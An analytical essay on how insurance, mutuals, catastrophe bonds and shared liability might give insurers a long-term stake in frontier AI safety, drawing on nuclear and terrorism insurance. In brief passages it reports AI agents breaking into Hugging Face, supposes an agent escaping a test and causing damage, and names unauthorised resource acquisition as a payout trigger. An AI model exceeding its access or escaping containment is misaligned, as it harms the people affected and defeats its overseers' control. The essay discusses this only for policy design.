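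In the earlier example, the 2027 insurer did not have to pay for an accident in 2030 caused by a carelessly trained AI model. Under a continuous policy, it would have had to pay unless someone had cancelled the policy before the accident.

Nuclear insurers can afford to provide cover for so long partly because each policy has a single limit for its whole life. Sixty annual policies, each with a $500m limit, could cost an insurer up to $30bn in total. One continuous policy with the same limit could cost at most $500m, unless ANI restores the limit after a claim, which it has generally agreed to do but doesn't have to.

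As the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States, ANI also has no competitors, so it can pay for an inspection without fearing that a rival will take the safer customer. Several insurers left the pool after September 11, 2001 because ANI's policies covered terrorism, and another left after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The pool shrank from 58 members in 1998 to 23 in 2019 but kept selling cover throughout, and it raised its limit by half in 2003, when other commercial insurance was scarce. A pool can therefore commit to providing cover for longer than any one member wants to stay in the business.

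### Premiums held back for ten years

ANI puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve that it can use only to pay claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it returns part of the money, and the amount depends on the whole industry's claims. In July 2018 it refunded $53m, about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008, but the refund on the 1989 premiums was only about 21%. Over 1957 to 2008 as a whole, owners got back about 62%.

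The refund seems to address the one-year problem directly, because owners can still earn money in ten years for being careful today. But the amounts are small. The average site paid a premium of about $1.5m in 2025, of which about $1.1m would go into the reserve. A 92% refund would be worth just over $1m in 2035, or about $400,000 today if the owner discounts future money at 10% a year.

An owner also has little control over its own refund. If one site causes a $10m claim and 56 sites share the cost equally, every site's refund falls by about $180,000, whether or not it caused the claim.

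Claims are also an imperfect measure of safety. By the end of 2018, ANI had spent about $371m responding to 243 incidents, including about $291m on ten class actions. Excluding Three Mile Island and one other large settlement, it spent nearly $15 on lawyers and other expenses for every $1 of compensation. A large refund may therefore mean that plants ran safely, that fewer people sued, or that courts dismissed weak cases faster.

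The reserve also limits how much the insurers gain when claims fall, because most of the saving goes to the reactor owners. The insurers share the remaining 25% of the premium, which has to cover engineers, administration, taxes and commissions as well as profit. They also keep the investment income on the reserve, which provides about half of what they earn from these risks.

Even in a serious accident, premiums that the owners had already paid could cover much of a full claim before the insurers' own capital was at risk. Reserve premiums from 2009 to 2017 came to about $640m before any claims, more than the $450m limit at the time.

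This helps explain why nuclear cover is so cheap. The owner of a single reactor pays about $1.1m a year for a $500m limit, or 0.22% of the limit, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested for AI cover. On the same limit, the 8% capital charge in the earlier pricing example would alone be $40m. ANI's members accept far less because the reserve absorbs part of the risk and each member takes a small share alongside unrelated business. An AI pool could spread its risk across members in the same way, but it would start with no reserve.

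### How the insurer rates a plant

Nuclear accidents are too rare for ANI to set premiums from past losses, so its underwriters rely on judgement. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, containment and operating record, and the people and property nearby. Size and location affect the premium most, but an owner can do little about either once the plant is built.

Basing premiums on the operating record rewards care more directly. The record includes radioactive releases, unusual events and how well the plant has followed federal rules. ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. Its engineers also inspect plants regularly and, as Trout describes, give the owners their reports and recommendations.

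ANI can get some of its risk information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own risk models for every operating reactor. These models estimate how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident. The commission's inspectors also recorded 422 findings in 2019, and it judged more than 99% of them to be of very low significance. An insurer without such a regulator would have to pay for much of this work or do without it.

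After Fukushima, the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, ANI's staff followed the accident closely and briefed the pool's members, but the pool did not change its premiums or reserves. American plants made safety improvements under guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Since premiums hadn't changed, they can't have been what persuaded owners to make those improvements.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

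ANI had been insuring reactors for about twenty years when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The plant's private liability cover and federal licence did not prevent the accident.

The insurance did help the people who lived nearby. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters were ready to pay their living expenses. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. In total they paid about $71m, roughly half of the $140m available at the time. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

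Reactor owners paid only slightly more for liability insurance after the accident. The industry's total premium rose by 13% in 1980 and 20% in 1981, and part of the increase probably paid for covering new reactors and for a higher coverage limit.

The plant owners made the more important changes themselves. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, collects lessons from accidents and near misses, and shares best practices. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover damage to their own plants. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO.

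After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that owners might not be able to pay to clean up their own sites, so it ordered them to carry at least $1.06bn of property insurance at each one. Only NEIL currently sells that cover, and it requires owners to accept INPO's inspections. In practice, then, an owner has to accept those inspections to keep its licence.

Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout also cites research that found INPO very effective.

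Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) have more at stake than those of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), because the other reactor owners bear the loss when NEIL pays for a wrecked plant. NEIL also reinsured about 27% of ANI's liability cover in 2019, so reactor owners carry part of that risk as well.

It is hard to tell how much INPO, NEIL, new federal rules and better risk analysis each improved nuclear safety, because they all arrived within a few years of each other and no comparable group of American reactors went without them. In the decade to 2020, six of the eight kinds of warning event that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks became less common and the other two did not change. The regulator, INPO and the insurers may each have contributed to this improvement.

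The history supports the fairly narrow conclusion that companies that insure one another can police one another, at least when a regulator makes it hard to leave the arrangement. It gives much less support to the idea that an ordinary liability policy makes a dangerous industry safer, because the nuclear industry already had such policies before the Three Mile Island accident.

American courts also disagree about whether doing more than the federal rules require gives an owner any legal protection. Federal appeals courts in three regions hold that a company that follows those rules is not liable, but the court in another region allowed two sisters exposed to radiation to rely on state law instead. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) reports that in May the Supreme Court declined to settle the question. Where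 following the rules is a complete defence, an insurer has little financial reason to ask owners to do more.

For severe accidents, however, ANI's policy waives most of the usual defences. Victims then only have to prove that a release from the plant caused their harm, which amounts to strict liability. But Three Mile Island did not meet the regulator's definition of a severe accident for this purpose. A law that makes AI developers strictly liable only for catastrophes could likewise exclude serious accidents if it sets the threshold too high.

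### Terrorism cover before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge. They knew that attacks happened, since a bomb had exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, but few had estimated their losses if a single attack destroyed several large buildings and killed thousands of people. The 2001 attacks cost insurers more than $30bn.

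Reinsurers carried much of that loss. Most of their contracts ran for a year, and at renewal the reinsurers excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. The insurers that depended on them then excluded it too, wherever state regulators allowed. When contracts last only a year, one disaster can quickly lead to a shortage of cover.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002, which in effect made the government a reinsurer. After several amendments, the main terms are:

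- Insurers that sell most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. Customers can usually decline it.
- The government pays only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200m.
- Each insurer has a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the relevant lines of business. Above that, the government pays 80% of the loss and the insurer pays 20%.
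- When losses for the year reach $100bn, the government stops paying, and so do insurers that have met their deductibles.
- The Treasury can recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, and in some cases it must.

Suppose an insurer that collected $2bn in premiums last year covers an office tower, and an attack causes a $1.4bn loss. The insurer pays the first $400m and $200m of the remaining $1bn, for a total of $600m. The government pays the other $800m.

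A public guarantee, like a one-year policy, can be too short to support long-term planning. Congress meant the terrorism insurance programme to last three years but has extended it four times, once after letting it lapse for twelve days in January 2015. The most recent extension, from December 2019, runs until the end of 2027. Unless Congress extends the programme again, a one-year policy that starts in July 2027 would outlast it. By contrast, Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act until the end of 2065.

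### Whether public guarantees make companies less careful

The terrorism programme clearly helped keep cover available, for example in nuclear insurance. ANI can cover terrorism at nuclear plants without exclusions because the government reinsures it. If the programme ended, ANI would probably replace each site's separate terrorism limit with one limit for the entire industry, as it did after September 2001. An attack on one plant could then leave nothing for victims of an attack on another.

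It is much less clear that the programme encourages prevention. The law doesn't require customers to improve their security, and the government charges insurers no premium for its share of the risk.

In the tower example, suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, and the owner could halve it by spending $500,000 a year on barriers and guards. This would reduce the expected loss by $700,000 a year, so it is worth doing. But $400,000 of that saving goes to the government and only $300,000 to the insurer. Even if the insurer passes on its whole share, the owner gets back less than the barriers and guards cost.

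The insurer gets an even smaller share of the savings from measures that limit the damage without preventing the attack. If stronger walls cut the loss in an attack from $1.4bn to $1.3bn, the insurer saves $20m and the government saves $80m.

A government premium based on risk could restore the missing discount, as in Trout's 2024 proposal for a compulsory indemnity. The surcharge after an attack doesn't restore it, because commercial policyholders pay whether or not they protected their buildings.

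Insurers keep a substantial share of the loss, so they still have reason to avoid insuring too many neighbouring buildings. Doing so protects the insurer but doesn't make the buildings safer. Even a perfectly priced discount for security measures might achieve little overall if barriers at one tower led attackers to choose another.

A government that takes on a company's liability can try to use supervision to replace the company's lost incentive to be careful. The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons sites and laboratories through contractors, agrees to pay for harm the contractors might cause. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this indemnity supports nuclear safety, but it has an interest in saying so because it depends on contractors that might refuse the work without an indemnity. An indemnity alone would normally make contractors less careful, so any safety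 benefit more likely comes from the department's powers to write their safety rules and fine them for violations.

A company may also take less care if it expects the government to rescue it, even without a formal promise. Trout calls this "charity hazard". The Price-Anderson cap limits the problem in one respect, because Congress has only agreed to consider helping victims. But the reactor's owner still benefits from the cap, since it pays nothing above that amount even if Congress refuses to help.

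### How much of this would work for AI

The nuclear scheme shows that an insurer can change its price every year and remain liable for old decisions. But nuclear insurers could promise this because they had no competitors, knew the most they could lose, and knew what they were insuring. Frontier AI differs from nuclear power and from terrorism in ways that affect all three conditions.

| | Nuclear power | Terrorism | Frontier AI |
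|---|---|---|---|
| Who could share a large loss | Owners of 95 reactors | Commercial policyholders across the country, and taxpayers | A few developers |
| How fast the risk changes | Slowly, because plants run for decades | Suddenly, as attackers change their plans | Within months |
| Legal ceiling on the loss | About $16.3bn per accident | $100bn per year | None |
| Public supervision | A regulator licenses and inspects each plant | Police and intelligence agencies, but no licence for a building's security | No US licence for frontier models |

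The small number of developers makes a collective fund much harder to build. To raise $15bn after an accident, five developers would each have to pay $3bn. The richest could, but a young company might not be able to. If one of the five failed, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, and the company most likely to fail is the one that had just caused the accident. The nuclear scheme has lost reactors only gradually, from the 102 counted by the Congressional Research Service (2018) to 95 now, and a higher maximum payment per reactor has more than made up for the difference.

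One advantage of a small group is that each developer would have more reason to control its own risk and could watch its rivals more easily. In a fund with five equal members, the developer that causes an accident would pay a fifth of the shared cost, compared with about 1% for the owner of a single reactor.

AI developers may be less willing to cooperate than nuclear utilities were. Most American utilities had a regional monopoly when they founded INPO, so they could share details of an embarrassing mistake without giving a competitor an advantage. AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and a safety report might reveal how a new model works. According to research that Trout cites, self-regulation in nuclear power also relied on peer pressure, on public trust that any one company could destroy for all of them, and on the constant threat of government action.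 One AI developer could plausibly destroy public trust in the others too, but the threat of government action depends on politics.

ANI bases much of its premium on facts that stay the same for decades, such as a reactor's size and the number of people living nearby. Frontier AI developers change much faster, and the most stable fact about them might be their ownership. An insurer rating them would have to rely much more on its own inspections and repeat them with every major model.

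The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that a very unlikely nuclear accident could also cost more than the two kinds of cover would pay. A fund as large as the nuclear one would cover about 3% of the harm in the earlier example of a $500bn AI disaster. Capping liability at that level would make the risk insurable by leaving victims or taxpayers with almost all of the loss.

The most serious difference may be that AI lacks a regulator. Federal law requires reactor owners to buy insurance, federal inspectors produce much of the evidence that insurers need, and a federal licence makes it hard to leave the mutual. The government was already licensing reactors when ANI insured the first one, whereas advocates sometimes present AI insurance as a way to manage AI while governments lack the expertise to regulate it.

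A licence also keeps a policy going after a plant stops earning money. The owner of a closed reactor must still look after the site, so someone remains to pay the premium until the dangerous material is gone. If an AI developer closed after publishing a model's weights, nobody would have to keep paying. Under wording like ANI's, cancellation would end cover for any later harm, while copies of the model stayed in use.

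## Ways to give insurers a stake beyond one year

One-year policies weaken long-term safety spending because safeguards can be slow to work, claims can arrive late, either side can leave at renewal, and a rival insurer can take a customer that has become safer. Lawmakers could change the contract, change who owns the insurer, or bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Each option requires someone to keep capital ready for longer, during which time AI will change a great deal.

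### Longer policies with agreed repricing

A longer policy could list events that let the insurer reset the price, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, so that a developer could not take on much riskier work without paying more. These events would not allow the insurer to withdraw the cover or cancel a discount the developer had already earned.

Suppose a developer's annual premium is $170m before an $8m discount for a new safeguard. In the third year, the developer starts a training run that adds $30m to expected claims. It keeps the discount, so its premium rises to $192m instead of $200m.

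Deciding who sets the $30m is the hard part. If the insurer can choose any figure, a developer that trains a frontier model every year effectively has an annual policy. A formula could set it instead, but one written in 2027 might measure the wrong things by 2030. An independent assessor is probably the best compromise, and governments could help by sharing evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, scores that no private evaluator could produce.

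Repricing brings in more premium when the risk rises, but it doesn't make two large claims in five years less likely. An insurer that promises a new $2bn limit each year may therefore still need extra capital. It could avoid this by offering one $2bn limit for the whole term, as nuclear insurers do. A claim in the first year could then leave nothing for the other four, so a mandate would have to require the developer to buy more cover after a large claim.

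A longer policy deals with the renewal problem and keeps rival insurers from taking the customer for a few years, but it does nothing about harm that first appears after the policy ends.

### Paying in advance for late claims

To deal with late claims, the law could require a developer to buy cover for future years at the time it creates the risk. For example, before publishing a model's weights, a developer might have to buy six years of cover for harm from that model and pay the whole premium in advance.

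In the earlier example of a published model, the insurer expected $1m of harm in the first year and $10m in each of the next five, but an annual policy charged only for the $1m. A prepaid policy would charge for all $51m, before interest and capital costs. The developer would face that bill while it could still decide not to publish, and the cover would continue even if the developer closed.

This would require keeping $2bn of capital ready for six years, which at the earlier charge of 8% a year would cost $960m, nearly nineteen times the expected harm. Much of the cover would also duplicate the annual policies of any developer that stayed in business. It would be cheaper for all developers that publish weights to pay into a single fund covering models whose developers have closed.

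The fund would have to charge more for dangerous models. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Such a fund compensates victims, but a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout describes it as the kind of scheme that, in theory, creates the worst moral hazard.

Fast technical change is less of a problem here than for other long contracts because published weights stay the same, so the insurer can test the model it is covering. But other people can still retrain the model or connect it to new tools, and the insurer can't raise the price when they do. Insurers might also refuse to sell six years of cover at a price a university or start-up could afford, in which case the rule would let only the richest companies publish weights.

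Claims about earlier harm can still arrive after a developer closes, even if its models go offline. The law could require each annual premium to include a contribution towards run-off cover, so that victims wouldn't depend on how a failing company spends its last cash.

### Refunds for safety work that succeeds

Nuclear insurers hold back most of each premium and return part of it ten years later, but the refund depends on the whole industry's claims. An AI insurer could instead tie each refund to the developer's own decisions.

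A refund that depends on claims would still be a weak incentive. Suppose an insurer holds back $20m of a developer's 2027 premium and returns it after ten years unless someone makes a claim over a model trained in 2027. If skipping some safety tests raises the chance of such a claim from 1% to 5%, the developer's expected refund falls by only $800,000. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth about $300,000 today, which is less than expensive tests would cost.

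The refund would work better if it depended on something an outsider could check sooner. A developer might get its money back in the fourth year if independent testers found that its new method of controlling models worked. The insurer shouldn't make that decision, since it would profit from keeping the money. If a trustee held the money, the developer could collect its refund even after changing insurers.

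Held-back premiums don't require the insurer to raise more capital, and could reduce how much it needs if it can use the money to pay claims. The developer supplies the cash instead, which is easy for a rich company but hard for a start-up. If the developer closed, the trustee could keep the money for late claims.

The test is the weak point, because developers would have several years to learn how to pass it, and a test written in 2027 might not reveal much about the models of 2030. Letting the testers update it would help, but would also make the refund less certain.

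### A mutual owned by the developers

If frontier developers formed a mutual and the law required them all to insure, the mutual would probably have no rivals to take its customers. It would have less reason than an outside insurer to stop insuring the industry after a bad year. It could also benefit from research that took several years to reduce claims.

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that AI developers could form mutuals, as competing companies have done before. It gives the example of large US law firms, many of which belong to mutuals even though they compete fiercely and could buy ordinary professional liability insurance.

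Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. These owners benefit directly when claims fall, understand one another's risks, and can put pressure on careless members. A list of successes doesn't show how many mutuals achieved nothing, but these explanations for the successes are plausible, and scholars broadly agree that mutuals control moral hazard better than insurers owned by outside investors.

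A mutual could also keep up with the technology more easily than other insurers, because developers could lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies have done in similar schemes. It could offer basic cover to members that met minimum standards and more cover to those that did better.

The members would have to provide most of the capital. Five developers would each need to commit $400m to support a $2bn limit. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to contribute expertise and a smaller share of the capital. The mutual would also need to keep covering models that a member trained before it left or closed, or late claims would remain a problem.

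### Whether a mutual would protect its members from outsiders

The mutual would be supposed to police the companies that own it. Under a negligence rule, it would gain from low industry standards and might even oppose a member that wanted to exceed them, because a higher standard would make the other members look careless in court.

Trout replies that a mandate guarantees insurers customers, so they lose nothing if the risk falls close to zero. Insurers may also want higher standards if the risk is very large or hard to predict. Strict liability is the more dependable answer because it removes the benefit of low standards.

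A mutual might also lobby against tougher liability laws. Trout notes that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts sometimes award more when they know a defendant is insured. He cites a study of changes to US liability law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of influence by insurers. Unlike those insurers, an AI mutual would be owned by a few of the richest companies in the world, but these companies can also lobby without a mutual.

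New developers face a more direct threat. *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that special AI liability laws would leave AI in the hands of a few dominant firms, because large companies can afford the legal and insurance costs and start-ups generally can't. A mandatory mutual could make this worse, because existing developers would decide whether a new rival could get the insurance it needed to operate.

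Trout's mandate would spare most start-ups because it would apply only to frontier developers. He suggests that if lawmakers extended it to smaller developers, the required cover could grow with the scale of their work. Lawmakers could let any company that the mutual rejects buy cover from the joint underwriting association that Trout proposes as a fallback. They could also give every developer that meets published standards the right to join the mutual and to appeal a rejection to someone outside the industry.

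Competition law also protects newcomers, but it could easily be weakened by accident. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would probably be lawful, but suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt. If the exemption also covered membership decisions, it would protect the exclusion of new developers, which is the conduct they have most reason to fear.

### How a catastrophe bond works

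Catastrophe bonds let investors such as hedge funds bear part of a disaster risk. Insurers and reinsurers mostly use them for natural disasters, but other companies can too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used them for earthquake cover.

Here is how a developer might use a three-year bond, with invented figures:

1. It sets up a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells $400m of bonds to investors.
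2. The vehicle keeps the $400m in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays 12% a year, or $48m, which goes to the investors along with the interest on the collateral.
4. If no event described in the contract happens within three years, the investors get their $400m back.
5. If an event causes $250m of covered losses, the vehicle releases that amount towards the victims' claims. The investors get back only $150m.

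Investors in a three-year catastrophe bond put up the money before any disaster happens, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent. The investors can't withdraw it after a bad year elsewhere in the market, so the cover doesn't need to be renewed for three years. But any remaining money goes back to them when the bond matures. If a model trained during those three years first caused harm a year after the bond matured, the bond would normally pay nothing.

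### The proposal for AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposes that frontier developers issue such bonds. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want a further four to six times that amount for taking the risk, so the developer would pay between 10% and 14% of the cover each year. Past catastrophe bonds have paid investors about two to five times the expected loss, with higher multiples for unfamiliar risks.

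If five developers each paid about $10m a year, the bonds would provide $350m to $500m of cover in total. The proposal suggests that the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years. At the same rates, a $2bn bond would cost $200m to $280m a year, compared with $170m for the policy in the earlier pricing example.

To reward safety, part of each developer's payment would depend on a new Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score based on audits and tests. Developers would have to disclose their risks and controls so that investors could judge them. The score could change during the bond's term to help account for new models.

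The pricing formula could reward safety much more than ordinary insurance does. Because the whole payment is a multiple of the expected loss, a developer that halved its expected loss would halve its payment. In the earlier insurance example, halving the risk cut the premium by only about 3%, since the insurer still had to keep $2bn ready. But bond investors also tie up the full amount however small the risk, so they would probably demand a higher multiple on a safer bond, which would shrink the discount.

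Trout and colleagues are cautious about bonds for other reasons. Full collateral makes them expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors know far less than developers about frontier models, so someone must still do the costly work of setting standards and assessing the risk. Investors also don't normally send engineers to make the developer safer, as a good insurer would.

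*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues that weak demand for AI bonds would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Weak demand might also mean that investors didn't understand the contract. The bonds would also be unattractive because a disaster that wiped them out would probably hit technology shares at the same time. The paper suggests that investors could offset this by betting against those shares.

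### What should trigger a payout

A hurricane bond can use wind speeds from a weather station as its trigger, but nobody has an equivalent measuring instrument for an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set amount | It follows the developer's actual liability | Victims and investors may wait years |
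| A measurable event happens, such as an AI system gaining access to too many resources without permission | It pays quickly | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | A careless developer shares the cost with careful ones |

The proposal suggests combining the first two. A measurable failure would move the money into a protected account, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This could also help with late claims, because the money would stay available after the bond's normal end date. Investors would want to be paid for the possible delay.

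A measurable trigger could still fire on a minor incident or miss a disaster. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a trigger based on unauthorised access might have frozen hundreds of millions of dollars, although nothing close to a catastrophe followed. If a model gave thousands of companies subtly bad advice, the losses could be enormous with no single event to measure. Insurers call this mismatch between the trigger and the loss "basis risk". *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 as a recent example.

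Fast technical change makes the mismatch worse, since a definition that suits the AI agents of 2027 may be useless by 2029. Evidence is also a problem, because an AI developer would own many of the logs that showed whether the trigger had occurred, whereas the sponsor of a hurricane bond doesn't own the weather station.

### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe that costs more than it can pay, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Each would pay according to its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Under the US nuclear scheme, by contrast, every large reactor's owner owes an equal share. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, models the proposal on the funds that US states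 use to pay customers of failed insurers.

The effect on safety comes mainly through the other developers. In the earlier example, a $200m safeguard halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $500bn disaster, but saved the developer only $25m a year because it could pay no more than $50bn. If four other developers could also lose $50bn each, the safeguard would save the five a total of $125m a year, which is still less than it costs. An equally effective $100m safeguard would be worthwhile for the group, but the first developer would adopt it only if the other four helped to pay for it or forced it to.

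Friedman expects developers that share liability to find ways to reduce one another's risks, such as joint audits, a mutual insurer, or agreements to develop and share tools for controlling AI. Each developer would benefit if its rivals used those tools. He also argues that sharing the cost need not make developers more reckless. If the others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, that developer has as much to lose as before. Any extra recklessness would also give its rivals more reason to watch it.

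However, he hesitates to require that the responsible developer fail first. That developer might be close to a major safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. The rule could therefore start at a fixed sum or let an official decide, and the other developers could treat their payments as a loan. This would weaken the arrangement considerably, because every large developer could claim to be close to an important discovery, and a company that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

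Shared liability has no policy term, so it could cover models whose developers have closed, depending on which companies have to contribute. If a model trained in 2027 causes a disaster in 2031, a company founded in 2030 could not have prevented it. Charging the companies that belonged to the scheme in 2027 would give them a reason to watch one another while the model is being trained, though some might have closed by 2031.

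Shared liability costs developers little until something goes wrong because they don't have to set capital aside in advance, but that also means the money might not be there when it is needed. One disaster could bankrupt several developers at once, and even a combined $250bn from five of them would cover only half of a $500bn loss. Insurance could pay the first part of the loss, and the developers would share liability for losses above that. None of this helps victims who can't establish that a developer is liable.

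### Which remedies would pay for slow research

In the earlier example, research that costs $25m today cuts a developer's premium by $8m a year from the fourth year to the tenth. With annual policies and a 10% chance of losing the discount at each renewal, those savings are worth only $16.5m, so the developer doesn't fund the research. The table shows the estimated value of the savings under each remedy.

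| | Time problems it eases | Who supplies the money | Value of the research to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual policies | None | Insurer | $16.5m |
| Five-year policies with agreed repricing | Renewal and rivals | Insurer | $21.6m to $27.4m |
| Prepaid cover for a model released in year four | Late claims | Insurer, for longer | $21.3m to $27.9m |
| A $12.4m refund in year four | Slow safeguards | Developer | $25m |
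| A mutual with five members that pays for the research | All four, at least partly | Members | $16.5m for each member, at a cost of $5m each |
| Three-year bonds for $100m of the cover | Renewal | Investors | $21.1m to $23.1m |
| Shared liability on its own | Late claims | All developers | $16.5m |

The range for five-year policies reflects two assumptions about what happens between renewals. The higher figure assumes a 10% chance of losing the discount every five years. The lower one assumes that reasons to withdraw the discount build up at 10% a year, which seems more realistic. In that case, the research would be worth buying only if the policy lasted at least eight years.

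With prepaid cover, the developer gets the savings on the day of release instead of later. The range runs from a 10% yearly discount for early payment to no discount. The developer could still lose its credit for the research before year four.

A refund can always be made large enough to make the research worthwhile for the developer. In this example, the insurer would hold back $3.1m a year for four years and return it all if the research passed an independent test. The yearly amount is less than 2% of a $170m premium, but the developer must be confident of passing.

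The bond figures use the proposal's pricing formula with a multiple of five and assume the index fully credits the research. Shared liability adds nothing by itself, because each developer's share would depend on its size and revenue. A developer that learned to control its models better would owe as much as before. Shared liability could still lead developers to pay for the research jointly.

The mutual makes the clearest difference, mainly because it splits the $25m cost of research among five companies that can all use the results. The length of its policies matters little. Each company pays $5m for savings worth $16.5m, even with the same unreliable renewals. If the research worked for only one member's models, the group would save less than it spent.

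### Measures that don't depend on premiums

A government could require a safeguard directly. The developer would then have to pay for it whether or not a future insurer gave a discount, and no insurer would need extra capital. Like an insurer's conditions, such a rule suits precautions that already work. But rules can become outdated. Friedman gives the example of a requirement to audit models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous.

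Requiring a discovery is much harder. A regulator could make developers spend $25m on research into controlling future models, but the developers might relabel work they were already doing.

Public funding suits this kind of research better, because many companies could use the results and the inventor may struggle to charge them. In the example, a public grant of $8.5m would close the gap between the research's cost and its value to the developer. Or the government could pay the full cost and publish the results. But outside researchers would need access to the newest models, and developers might cut their own research budgets in response.

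The money could come from developers. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could charge for covering the most extreme losses, and note that the US nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar layered scheme for AI but introduce it in stages.

Courts could also make developers pay for disasters that almost happened. Weil has long argued for punitive damages in near-miss cases. These damages go beyond compensating the victim and would reflect the catastrophe the developer risked, even if the actual harm was small. He wants developers to pay before a catastrophe happens because nobody can collect full damages after a large enough one.

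An AI agent might escape a test and do $1m of damage. If experts conclude that the same failure had a 1% chance of causing a $500bn disaster, the expected loss was $5bn. A rich developer could pay that, and the threat of having to would strongly encourage it to improve containment. Near misses are also likely to be more common than catastrophes, so developers would get the warning sooner.

If the experts put the chance at one in 10,000 instead, the figure falls to $50m. A court would have to choose between the two figures with little evidence, and insurers have the same difficulty in setting a premium. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the policy would need strict reporting rules and protection for employees who disclose them.

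Scholars disagree about whether such awards would do more good than harm. Weil wants to expand punitive damages, while Trout and colleagues point out that limiting or banning them would make AI liability easier to insure. If a government required developers to buy insurance while exposing them to unpredictable multibillion-dollar awards, insurers might refuse to sell it. Excluding punitive damages from the compulsory policy would reduce that problem, but developers would then have to pay the damages themselves, and small developers might be unable to.
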